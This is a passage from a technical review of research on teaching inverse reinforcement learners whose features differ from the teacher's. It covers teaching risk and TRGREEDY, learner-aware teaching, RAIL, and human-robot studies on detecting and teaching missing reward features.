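Some of the good scores at high risk are weak evidence about the learner, because the bound there is too loose to exclude any outcome. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that γ = 0.9, the reward weights are normal draws scaled to length one, and the agent always starts from the same square. The best and worst of 100 such weights are typically about 0.25 and −0.25, so returns differ by at most about 5. The diameter is at least 12.7, the distance between staying in the starting region and moving next door at once. The bound can therefore exclude an outcome only when the teaching risk is below about 0.39. A random worldview needs about 85 sensors to bring the risk that low.

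Random worldviews are also an easy kind of mismatch. Suppose the agent starts in the best region, so the teacher stays there. A learner with 20 random sensors has a teaching risk of about 0.89, but each sensor responds to every region, so each region produces its own pattern of 20 readings. Another policy can match the demonstration only if the best region's pattern is a weighted average of the other regions' patterns. With 20 normal draws per region, the chance of this is about 1% at most. A learner that matches the demonstration therefore almost always has to copy the teacher exactly, and loses no reward.

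A second learner, with 20 sensors that each detect a single region, also has an average teaching risk of about 0.89, but there is an 80% chance that it cannot detect the best region. In that case, its sensors show only that the teacher stayed out of the 20 regions they cover. Any policy that also avoids those regions matches the teacher on every sensor, including one that settles in the worst region it can reach without crossing them. A car without a microphone is more like this second learner, so the high scores in the plots may overstate how well learners that simply lack a feature would do.

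Even with harsher worldviews, the experiment would still test the average learner, because it records only the one policy that this algorithm happened to find for each worldview. Theorem 1 covers every policy that matches, including the worst. For the learner that sees only the middle of the five-cell world, for example, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm scores 0.59 or 0.41 when it starts from coin tosses. Repeating the run would never reveal the worst match, which scores 0. Testing how tight the bound is would require solving the linear program for the worst match in each of the 500 worldviews. The high scores show that disasters were rare for this algorithm, but a different algorithm might not avoid them.

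### The features that TRGREEDY taught first

In another experiment, Haug and colleagues examined which features TRGREEDY tends to select. They used a 10-by-10 grid with 25 regions. Two regions had high rewards, two were obstacles with large negative rewards, and the rest had rewards near zero. The learner started with a random worldview of five sensors. Over 100 runs, TRGREEDY usually selected a high-reward region or an obstacle first.

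This result was almost certain in advance, because TRGREEDY teaches single regions in descending order of absolute weight when the learner starts with no features. The experiment confirms that five random sensors don't often change this order. But it measures only what TRGREEDY chose to teach, not how well the learner did afterward. That matters because teaching an obstacle and teaching a goal can help the learner by very different amounts, as teaching the worst and best cells did in the five-cell world.

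### TRGREEDY against random choice and simulation

The third experiment did measure performance. It compared TRGREEDY with two other ways of choosing what to teach:

- RANDOM picks any feature that the learner doesn't have yet.
- PERFGREEDY simulates the learner's training with each remaining feature and teaches the one that leads to the highest return.

Haug and colleagues ran 100 trials with a discount factor of 0.9. Each trial used a new 20-by-20 grid and 70 randomly chosen teachable features. They plotted the results for up to 50 taught features.

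TRGREEDY clearly beat RANDOM, and PERFGREEDY did slightly better than TRGREEDY. Haug and colleagues call the advantage over RANDOM significant, but they give standard deviations and no statistical test. With 100 trials, though, the standard error of an average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so even a modest gap between the curves would be reliable. The performance scale in their plot is marked from 0.5, which is chance level, to 0.9.

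PERFGREEDY performs slightly better than TRGREEDY but requires more computation. To teach 50 features out of 70, it simulates 70 training runs in the first round, 69 in the second, and so on, 2,275 in total. TRGREEDY instead computes 2,275 teaching risks, each requiring only a little linear algebra, and the learner trains 50 times. The scale for the runtime of a single round goes up to 20 seconds.

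PERFGREEDY also had the advantage of simulating the exact algorithm that the learner used, which a real teacher often wouldn't know. Haug and colleagues didn't test PERFGREEDY with a learner whose algorithm differed from the one it simulated. Such a test would show how much knowing the algorithm helps.

TRGREEDY beat RANDOM even in a range where lowering the teaching risk guaranteed nothing. By the rough calculation above, the bound guarantees nothing unless the risk is below 0.39. A learner that started with few sensors would still have an average risk of about √0.3 = 0.55 even if the teacher taught it all 70 features. Teaching risk therefore worked there as a rule of thumb for ranking features, a use the theorems don't justify.

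A reviewer of the submitted paper by Haug and colleagues found the experiments "not convincing", asked how much the results varied, and suggested testing the choice of sensors in a real setting. The submission averaged its results over 30 trials. The published version uses 100 trials and shows the standard deviations, but all its experiments are still on grids.

### Outside the gridworlds

No replication of TRGREEDY seems to have appeared since, on grids or in richer environments. Later work on teaching inverse reinforcement learners has mostly gone back to assuming shared features. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), for example, assumes that teacher and learner observe the same features and that these can express the true reward, so it provides no evidence about teaching risk.

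One experiment on simulated roads tests a claim behind feature teaching, that better demonstrations can't make up for a reward the learner can't express. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) taught a learner to drive on several types of road. On one type, the teacher earned 1 for driving in a lane reserved for cars with several passengers, but lost 5 if police were present. The learner's reward had one weight for the lane and one for police, so it couldn't express that police matter only to a driver in that lane.

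The experiments used two teachers. One picked demonstrations at random, while the other, an adaptive teacher, regularly tested the learner and demonstrated whatever it was worst at. Neither made any progress on the road with the reserved lane. Across all the roads, the adaptive teacher did worse than the random one because it kept returning to that road, the only one the learner could not learn.

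Kamalaruban and colleagues then gave the learner a reward that also included the square of a weighted sum of the features. Squaring a sum of "lane" and "police" produces a term for the product of the two, the missing feature. Both teachers could now teach the task, and the adaptive one was much faster. This is good evidence that the learner's features were the obstacle, because the roads and the teachers stayed the same. However, the result averages ten runs of one task, and the teachers didn't choose the new feature, so it supports the premise of TRGREEDY but not the algorithm.

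TRGREEDY also assumes that the teacher knows what the learner perceives. Balzan, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation*, simulated a teacher that has to learn this. Three groups of 30 students try to identify a concept described by 15 yes-or-no features, some of which each group cannot observe. The teacher estimates how likely each group is to observe each feature and updates these estimates from the students' responses. Lessons that combined this tracking with questions from the students took fewer steps as the teacher gained experience with the groups. After experience with 40 concepts, these lessons were shorter on average than those of the other methods that taught every student the concept. The simulation contains no rewards or policies, and the teacher works around the students' blind spots without removing them. But it suggests that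 a teacher could learn a learner's worldview from feedback before choosing what to teach.

### Demonstrations for a learner with its own preferences

A teacher can change its demonstrations instead of what the learner perceives. In the five-cell world, this made the worst outcome less harmful but could not make it positive. Changing the demonstrations helps much more when the learner perceives every rewarded feature but will not imitate some behaviour.

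*Learner-aware Teaching* studies such learners. A small example, not from the paper, shows why the best behaviour can be a bad demonstration for them. Suppose an agent can collect up to 10 objects. Stars are worth 1 each and pluses 0.9, but the learner will collect at most one star because it dislikes something near them. An ordinary teacher demonstrates 10 stars and no pluses. The learner looks for the acceptable policy with the closest feature expectations. Because the teacher collected no pluses, that policy is one star and no pluses, which earns 1. If the teacher instead demonstrates one star and nine pluses, the learner can match this exactly and earn 9.1.

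A learner-aware teacher finds this demonstration by maximising the true return over only the policies that the learner is willing to follow. When the learner's limits are linear constraints, this is a linear program. The experiments mostly used a learner with soft preferences, which it weighs against matching the demonstration. The teacher has to predict how this learner will respond to each possible demonstration, so the learner's optimisation problem is nested inside the teacher's. The teacher replaces the learner's problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, then searches for a good demonstration from two starting points.

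The test worlds were 10-by-10 grids with two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2 each. Green objects lay near the stars and yellow ones near the pluses. The learners differed in how far they wanted to stay from the green and yellow objects. The table shows their average returns over ten random worlds.

| What the learner avoids | Ordinary teacher | Learner-aware teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
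| Being within one cell of a green object | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Also being two cells from a green object or on a yellow one | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also being one cell from a yellow object | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also being two cells from a yellow object | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The gains are large, and the standard errors are at most 0.30. The gains shrink down the table because learners that avoid more have less reward within reach. They also depend on how much weight the learner gives its preferences. In the table, preferences count twice as much as matching the teacher. When matching counted ten times as much as preferences, all the learners earned between 8.3 and 8.5 with either teacher, so there was nothing to gain from adapting.

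The teacher in the table knows the learner's preferences exactly. The paper also tests teachers that must discover them by watching the learner's responses. In the example with stars and pluses, one round is enough. The learner answers a demonstration of 10 stars with one star and no pluses. Suppose the learner always picks the acceptable policy closest to the demonstration, and mixtures of acceptable policies are also acceptable. Then no acceptable policy can collect more than one star, because mixing such a policy with the learner's answer would give an acceptable policy closer to the demonstration. The teacher can now demonstrate one star and nine pluses.

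One of the paper's adaptive teachers works in this way, ruling out some of the possible policies each round. The other demonstrates slightly better behavior than the learner's last attempt. Both came close to the returns achieved with full knowledge of the preferences. The first got slightly worse after its third round because the simulated learner only approximated the closest policy, and the errors led to incorrect inferences by the teacher.

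### A teacher that uses only what the student can see

Changing the demonstrations can also help a student that may be unable to match its teacher at all, such as the driving program that cannot see tail lights. In RAIL, Mammadov and colleagues restrict the teacher while it is still learning the task.

RAIL trains one neural network to encode the teacher's observations and another to encode the student's, so that observations of the same state get similar codes and observations of different states get different codes. Information that only the teacher has can't help the codes agree, so it tends to drop out. The teacher then learns the task by reinforcement learning from its codes alone, and the student runs the same policy on its own codes. RAIL keeps the encoders fixed while the policy is learning, because training them together would push the encoders to include the teacher's private information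 again.

They tested RAIL on four tasks:

- In Corners, the agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and must reach one of the four corners. Only the teacher knows which.
- In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the surrounding cells and the student only the three in front of it.
- In CollectHealth, the agent gathers five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, while the student has a first-person camera.
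- In QuarterCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast. The teacher reads its joint positions and speeds, and the student sees only the right half of a video of it.

The table gives the student's score, with its teacher's score in brackets. The scores are success rates for the first three tasks and returns for QuarterCheetah, averaged over five training runs. DAgger is a common method in which the student acts and the teacher gives the right action for each state the student reaches. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward when the teacher acts in ways the student can't imitate.

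| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an unrestricted teacher | 0.24 (1.00) | 0.12 (1.00) | 0.28 (1.00) | −268 (2,187) |
| DAgger | 0.38 (1.00) | 0.15 (1.00) | 0.84 (1.00) | −484 (2,187) |
| *Student-Informed Teacher Training* | 0.37 (0.93) | 0.74 (0.95) | 0.49 (0.93) | 721 (963) |
| RAIL | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.99) | 2,510 (2,628) |
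| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

In Corners, the unrestricted teacher always heads straight for the target, so from the centre it goes to each corner equally often. A student trained by ordinary copying doesn't know the target, so it picks a corner at random and is right a quarter of the time, close to the 0.24 in the table. If it picks the wrong corner, it has never seen a demonstration of what to do next. A RAIL teacher doesn't know the target either, so it has to learn to search the corners, and the student can copy that search.

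Although the success rate is perfect, touring the corners lowers the average reward. A teacher that knows the target needs 4 moves to reach it, while the fastest tour of the corners takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, which is 16 on average. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward and reaching the target adds 1, so the best average reward falls from 0.96 to 0.84. As in the five-cell world, the teacher gives up some of its own reward to demonstrate something the learner can use.

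In a control experiment, Mammadov and colleagues used the three rival methods from the table, and a fourth, to train students whose observations carried the same information as the teacher's. With each method, the students matched their teachers on the first three tasks and came close on QuarterCheetah. Missing information, rather than a weakness in the methods, was therefore the main cause of the earlier failures. Nguyen and colleagues' results with a rebuilt driving expert support the same conclusion, but their experiment had no such control.

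Two further tests examined how RAIL works. In Corners, a separate network predicted the target from the teacher's codes with 25.4% accuracy, which is about chance. It predicted the agent's own position, which teacher and student both observe, with 100% accuracy. When the researchers let the policy change the encoders during training, the student's success rate in Corners fell from 1.00 to 0.28, although its teacher still succeeded every time.

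The benefit of a teacher depends on the task. Reinforcement learning from the student's own observations also solved Corners and TunnelVision perfectly, and RAIL outperformed it only in the two tasks where the student learns from images. RAIL can also reuse its encoders. After the researchers changed which objects the agent had to collect in CollectHealth, they trained a new policy on the teacher's observations alone. The student then scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when they trained everything from scratch.

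RAIL has no guarantee like Theorem 1, so there is no proven bound on the loss if some private information stays in the codes. It also needs observations from both the teacher and the student at the same moments. A simulator can produce both from its internal state, but on a real robot someone has to install and synchronise the teacher's extra sensors.

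## Experiments with people and robots

In the simulations, the teacher usually knew the reward and often knew what the learner perceived. A person teaching a household robot can't write down the reward as a list of weights and has rarely seen the robot's list of features. Someone has to notice that a feature is missing before anyone can teach it.

Most experiments on this problem use a robot arm that carries a cup past a laptop and a person. The robot's features are numbers such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from the laptop.

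### When no known feature explains the teacher

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot estimate how well it could explain what a person did. Their model says that a person chooses a path τ with probability

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β · ⟨w, Φ(τ)⟩)

Here Φ(τ) is the total of each of the robot's features along the path, and w is a weight vector of length one. Every path is equally likely if β is 0, and the person almost always takes the best path when β is large. Most methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it together with w and uses the estimate as a measure of its confidence. If every w makes the person's choice look arbitrary, the estimate of β is low and a feature may be missing.

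As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose five paths score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the robot's only feature. If the person takes the path that scores 4, a higher β always fits the choice better. If the person takes the path that scores 2, the best fit is β = 0, whether the robot assumes that the feature is good or bad. If the person takes the path that scores 3, the best fit is β = 0.57, which is consistent both with a person who was slightly clumsy and with one who also cared about something else.

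In one test, 12 people guided a real robot arm from a cupboard shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

| What the people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | The robot's conclusion from all 12 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with fairly high confidence |
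| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, with the lowest confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Low confidence, leaning towards the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | The right weights, with fairly high confidence |

The first two rows are what the researchers hoped for. In the last row, the robot had low confidence after single demonstrations even though it had the feature. By the robot's definition, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Low confidence can therefore occur when the robot has the right feature but its definition differs from the person's.

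### A correlated feature can hide the gap

The third row shows the method's main weakness. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed far from the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that only the laptop mattered. Other people demonstrated a short path around their body and ignored the laptop, which left the robot with low confidence.

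Bobu and colleagues call this a limitation, but add that the robot may still do its original task well by using the other feature. That is true only while the laptop stays where it is. If someone moves it to the other end of the table, the robot will avoid the laptop and may carry hot coffee over the person. The delivery planner has the same problem when schools happen to be on exactly the streets that have shops.

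An even simpler case occurs in the five-cell world, where the maximum entropy learner that sees only the middle cell wrongly infers that the teacher dislikes that cell. In the model above, the learner's weight of −3.46 corresponds to w = −1 and β = 3.46, so it is also confident in its mistake.

Varied demonstrations help, because a substitute feature that explains one path may fail to explain another. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation was lower than in the first row, where the laptop was what actually mattered. But a longer list of features can make detection harder. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with more ways to explain behaviour will more often find one that fits, and will need much more human input before it detects that no single explanation fits everything.

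### Pushing the robot while it works

People can also correct a robot by pushing it as it moves. The robot then has to react within moments, which leaves no time to compare every possible w and β. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. Let u be the person's push, and u* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimated confidence is then

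β ∝ 1 / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and only the downward part of a push changes it. Someone pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways. A push of 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in squared effort is 25 − 9 = 16. If the sideways part had been 1 unit, the difference would have been 1 and the confidence 16 times as high. A large difference suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot doesn't represent.

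The robot changes its weights less when a push is harder to explain. Another 12 people tested this on four tasks. In two of them, people had to correct the robot on a feature it lacked, such as the angle of the cup. On those two tasks, the robot ended up closer to the intended behaviour than one that learned from every push without this adjustment (p = 0.001). On the other two, the methods performed about equally well (p = 0.999).

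Although the robot avoids learning something false, it still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright. In the questionnaires, the two methods differed significantly on unintended learning, but not on whether the robot completed the task or understood what the person wanted.

### When the teacher looks for the gap

The person may also be able to spot the gap if the robot shows what it expects. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that learns to sort objects into bins. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it thinks the object belongs. It turns its gaze faster when it is more confident.

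The first experiments used simulated teachers who were unsure which features the learner had. Such a teacher keeps a list of possible learners and updates how likely each one is after every prediction the learner makes. For example, if some objects belong in the bin of the same shape but the robot keeps looking at the nearest bin, the teacher thinks it more likely that the robot lacks a shape feature.

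When the simulated learner lacked a feature, feedback did not help it learn the task, because it could not represent the right rule. But feedback let teachers narrow down which features were missing and estimate the learner's performance almost perfectly. Teachers without feedback considerably overestimated it. A teacher who receives feedback can therefore tell when more examples will not help.

This is closer than the confidence method to what TRGREEDY needs, because it points to a particular feature. It works only if the true learner is on the teacher's list. Huang and colleagues suggest that a teacher could consider every subset of the features, which is easy with the three features in their simulation, but 20 features have more than a million subsets.

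Huang and colleagues also tested feedback with human teachers, in an online study with 87 participants and a study with a physical robot. Feedback could improve both the teaching and people's understanding of what the learner could do. With the physical robot, the effects were stronger when people knew what its gaze meant. Some people who did not know thought the gaze was a simple acknowledgement. The finding that a teacher can identify the missing feature comes from the simulations.

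### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Once a person notices that the robot is missing a feature, they need a way to teach it. People can't easily write a formula for "too close to the laptop", and they can't reliably give exact scores to hundreds of positions. Feature Expansive Reward Learning, Bobu and colleagues' method for teaching features one at a time, requires only an ordering of positions by how strong the feature is. The person places the robot's arm where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it to where the feature is weakest. This movement is called a feature trace.

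The robot trains a neural network φ that gives each state s a number. Earlier states in a trace should get higher values than later ones. For any two states, the network's values imply a probability that s ranks above s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum runs over pairs of states from the same trace, with s before s′. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the value falls by 2 from s to s′, and 2.13 if it rises by 2.

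The ordering alone would allow one trace to run from 10 down to 8 and another from 3 down to 0, although both start right above the laptop. The second sum discourages this by comparing the starting states of different traces with one another, and likewise the final states. Each pair adds a minimum of 1.39 when its two values are equal, and 2.25 when they differ by 2. λ sets the weight of this sum. If a trace starts or ends partway along the scale, the person can give that position as a percentage.

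A few traces provide many comparisons because every pair of states in a trace counts as one. In one set of experiments, the traces had 31 states on average. A trace of that length gives 465 ordered pairs, so ten give 4,650, plus 90 pairs of starts and ends.

When a push leaves the robot with low confidence, the method proceeds as follows:

1. The robot asks the person for traces of the missing feature.
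2. It trains the network and adds the result to its list of features, with a weight of 0.
3. It returns to the original push and uses it to adjust the new weight.
4. It plans a new path.

The robot can learn only what its sensors already register. Its input included the positions of its joints and of the objects, so it already had the information about the laptop, but it lacked a compact feature to which it could attach a weight. It could not learn from any trace to avoid hot objects if nothing in its input depended on temperature.

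### How well people teach features

The researchers first taught six features themselves on a real robot arm and checked the results on 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough for simple features such as height above the table. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects.

Correlations caused trouble here too, because the network often picked up accidental relationships between positions and orientations when it received both. The researchers therefore gave it only one kind of input for each feature. That choice requires knowing in advance which kind matters.

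Next, 12 people with technical backgrounds each taught three features with ten traces per feature. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much better than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from the researchers' own (p = 0.096). With so few people, this doesn't show that beginners teach as well as experts. The researchers also told participants which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out which features a robot is missing.

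The main comparison was with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to train a neural network that computes the reward without a list of features.

| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Accuracy of the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature, with two already known | Researchers | Feature teaching better (p < 0.0001) |
| One missing feature, with two already known | Participants | Feature teaching better (p < 0.0001) |
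| Everything, with one to three features in the reward | Researchers | Feature teaching better (p < 0.0001) |
| Everything, with one to three features in the reward | Participants | No significant difference |

The second row is the most convincing because feature teaching produced the more accurate reward even though its features came from beginners using a mouse. Deep inverse reinforcement learning had expert demonstrations from the real arm, with about twice as many states as the traces.

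In the last row, where the whole reward depended on features taught by beginners, their errors were large enough to cancel this advantage. The researchers suspect that the awkward simulator caused the errors and expect better results with a real arm, which is plausible but untested. Even in the rows with participants, experts supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, so no participant taught a complete reward.

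### Moving the objects instead of the arm

Feature traces have trouble separating objects that stand close together. If a cup always stands 30 centimetres to the left of a laptop, then "above the laptop" and "30 centimetres to the right of the cup" describe the same place. The robot can't determine whether that place is bad because of the laptop, the cup or the place itself, however the person moves the arm.

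In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats its movement while the person moves the laptop, until the movement is acceptable. The arm's path and posture stay the same, so they can't explain the improvement. The edit also gives the robot a second environment, in which the two descriptions refer to different places.

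To learn from such edits, the robot has to describe the world in terms of relationships. One of the models lists each object's position relative to the gripper, its type, and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. In this description, moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the gripper to the right. A network scores each object separately, and the feature is roughly the highest score.

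They tested the models with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. When they taught with arm movements, every model learned to avoid the area where the two objects had originally stood. When they taught by moving the laptop instead, the relational model learned nearly the right feature. Two graph networks, which work out the relationships themselves, linked the feature to the laptop but marked too large an area as bad. The original network for feature traces could not link the feature to the laptop.

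In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm with an open cup and added traces with a closed cup to show that position didn't matter in that case. The graph networks came close to zero error for the closed cup. The original network treated both cups alike because its input didn't include whether a cup was open.

These experiments test what the networks can learn from good data. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would choose useful edits. An edit might also have exposed the mistake in the earlier experiment with the coffee cup. If the person moves the laptop closer to the arm's path and remains satisfied, the laptop can't have been the reason for the detour. But the person would have to suspect the laptop already to think of moving it.

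### Features that the person neglected

A robot can have the right features and still learn the wrong weights if people demonstrate some features poorly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own level of attention, β_i:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · w_i · Φ_i(τ))

The demonstrations depend only on the product β_i · w_i, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish indifference (w_i = 0) from inattention (β_i = 0).

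The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the ones the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations. It considers every combination of neglected features, so four features give 16 combinations and eight give 256. To limit the number of combinations, a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it uses a high β for the features it named and a low β for the rest. It does the opposite for the original demonstrations. If a new demonstration stays far from the laptop but tilts the cup, the robot learns about the laptop without concluding that tilting is fine.

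Merker and colleagues tested the requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot simply asked for a demonstration; in another, it first showed how it would do the task; and in the third, it named the neglected feature. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the robot's preferred paths, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best paths.

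| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). But only the demonstrations in the last row received the special weighting, so the comparison also changed the learning method. Without the weighting, those demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, much like the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.18).

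Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on. That is a fair defence of the method as a whole, but the result doesn't show that explanations improve the demonstrations themselves. The gain is also small, at 2% of the range.

The demonstrations did change in one respect: participants who heard the name of a feature mostly said they had emphasised it, and they controlled the other features less tightly. Those who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. Even when the robot named the feature, people responded differently. When it said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people moved as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before.

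The 12 participants did not find demonstrations significantly easier after an explanation. Five preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred neither. By a rough calculation, a within-person comparison of 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

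The robot in this study had all four relevant features from the start, and the researchers told participants about all four goals. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test detection with people either. Its results are evidence about repairing weak demonstrations, but not about supplying a feature that the robot lacks.

### Asking people to compare two paths

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already found the task hard. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot show two paths and ask which one the person preferred.

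The robot asks about the pair of paths from which it expects to learn the most about the weights. This works poorly if the robot starts out confident but wrong about the neglected feature, because it spends its first questions correcting that mistake. The new method keeps what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features, erases what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the robot picks paths that differ in them.

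In simulation, this improved the reward by 13% on average after five questions, compared with the standard method. In a later study, 12 people answered ten questions per task in each of four conditions, with or without the corrected starting beliefs and with or without an explanation that named the neglected feature. Both changes helped significantly. Each worked about as well as the other on its own, and using both worked best.

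Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. In the study with demonstrations, explanations had no significant effect on workload, possibly because physically guiding a robot arm takes the same effort whatever the person is thinking about.

The effects on reward were much clearer than in the earlier study, but the conditions were more controlled. Participants watched simulated paths on a screen. A computer had generated the weak demonstrations, so the robot started with the same beliefs for every participant, and the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected. Errors in detecting that feature would reduce the benefit, because the robot would erase something it had learned correctly.

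Focusing on one feature for too long can also do harm. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the reward rose during the first few explained questions and then fell. The answers showed that distance to the laptop mattered, but not how much compared with keeping the cup upright. The weight vector has a length of at most one, so if the laptop's weight grows to 0.8, the other weights together can have a length of at most 0.6. One participant also said it was unclear how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

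### What the experiments measure instead of teaching risk

These studies measure how accurate the learned features or rewards are, how good the robot's paths are and what participants thought of the teaching, but none measures teaching risk. Most of the participant studies had 12 people in each experiment, and many participants came from a university campus or had experience with robots. The research groups also overlap. Andreea Bobu is an author of every participant study described here except the one on robot gaze, and Anca Dragan, an author of the gaze study, also worked on two of Bobu's.

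There is a formal measure of the mismatch between people's and robots' features, but it answers a different question. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, ask how well a linear map F can recover the human's features φ_H from the robot's features φ_R:

alignment = −min Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of robot features)

The minimum is over all maps F, and the sum runs over the situations that the human and robot might observe. The last term penalises long lists of features, because irrelevant features make false explanations more likely.

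The alignment measure does not depend on the reward, so it can differ from teaching risk. If the delivery planner's map shows a single desirability score for each street, the teaching risk is zero, but nobody can recover the locations of schools and shops from that score. If schools are on exactly the streets with shops, the planner can recover its missing feature perfectly, yet its teaching risk remains 0.667. In that city, the alignment measure correctly indicates that the missing feature does no harm.

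Some of the robot experiments contain enough information to calculate a teaching risk. When Bobu and colleagues tested robots with one missing feature, the true reward gave a weight of 0 to the cup's angle, 10 to the other known feature and 10 to the missing one. When this set of weights is scaled to length one, the missing feature's weight is 0.707, so the robot's teaching risk was 0.707 before the lesson and would have been zero after a perfect one.

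After an imperfect lesson, the published errors in the learned reward combine the effects of a poor feature and wrong weights. To separate the two, researchers could find the weights on the learned features that best fit the true reward across the test positions. The remaining error would be the part of the reward that the robot still could not express.
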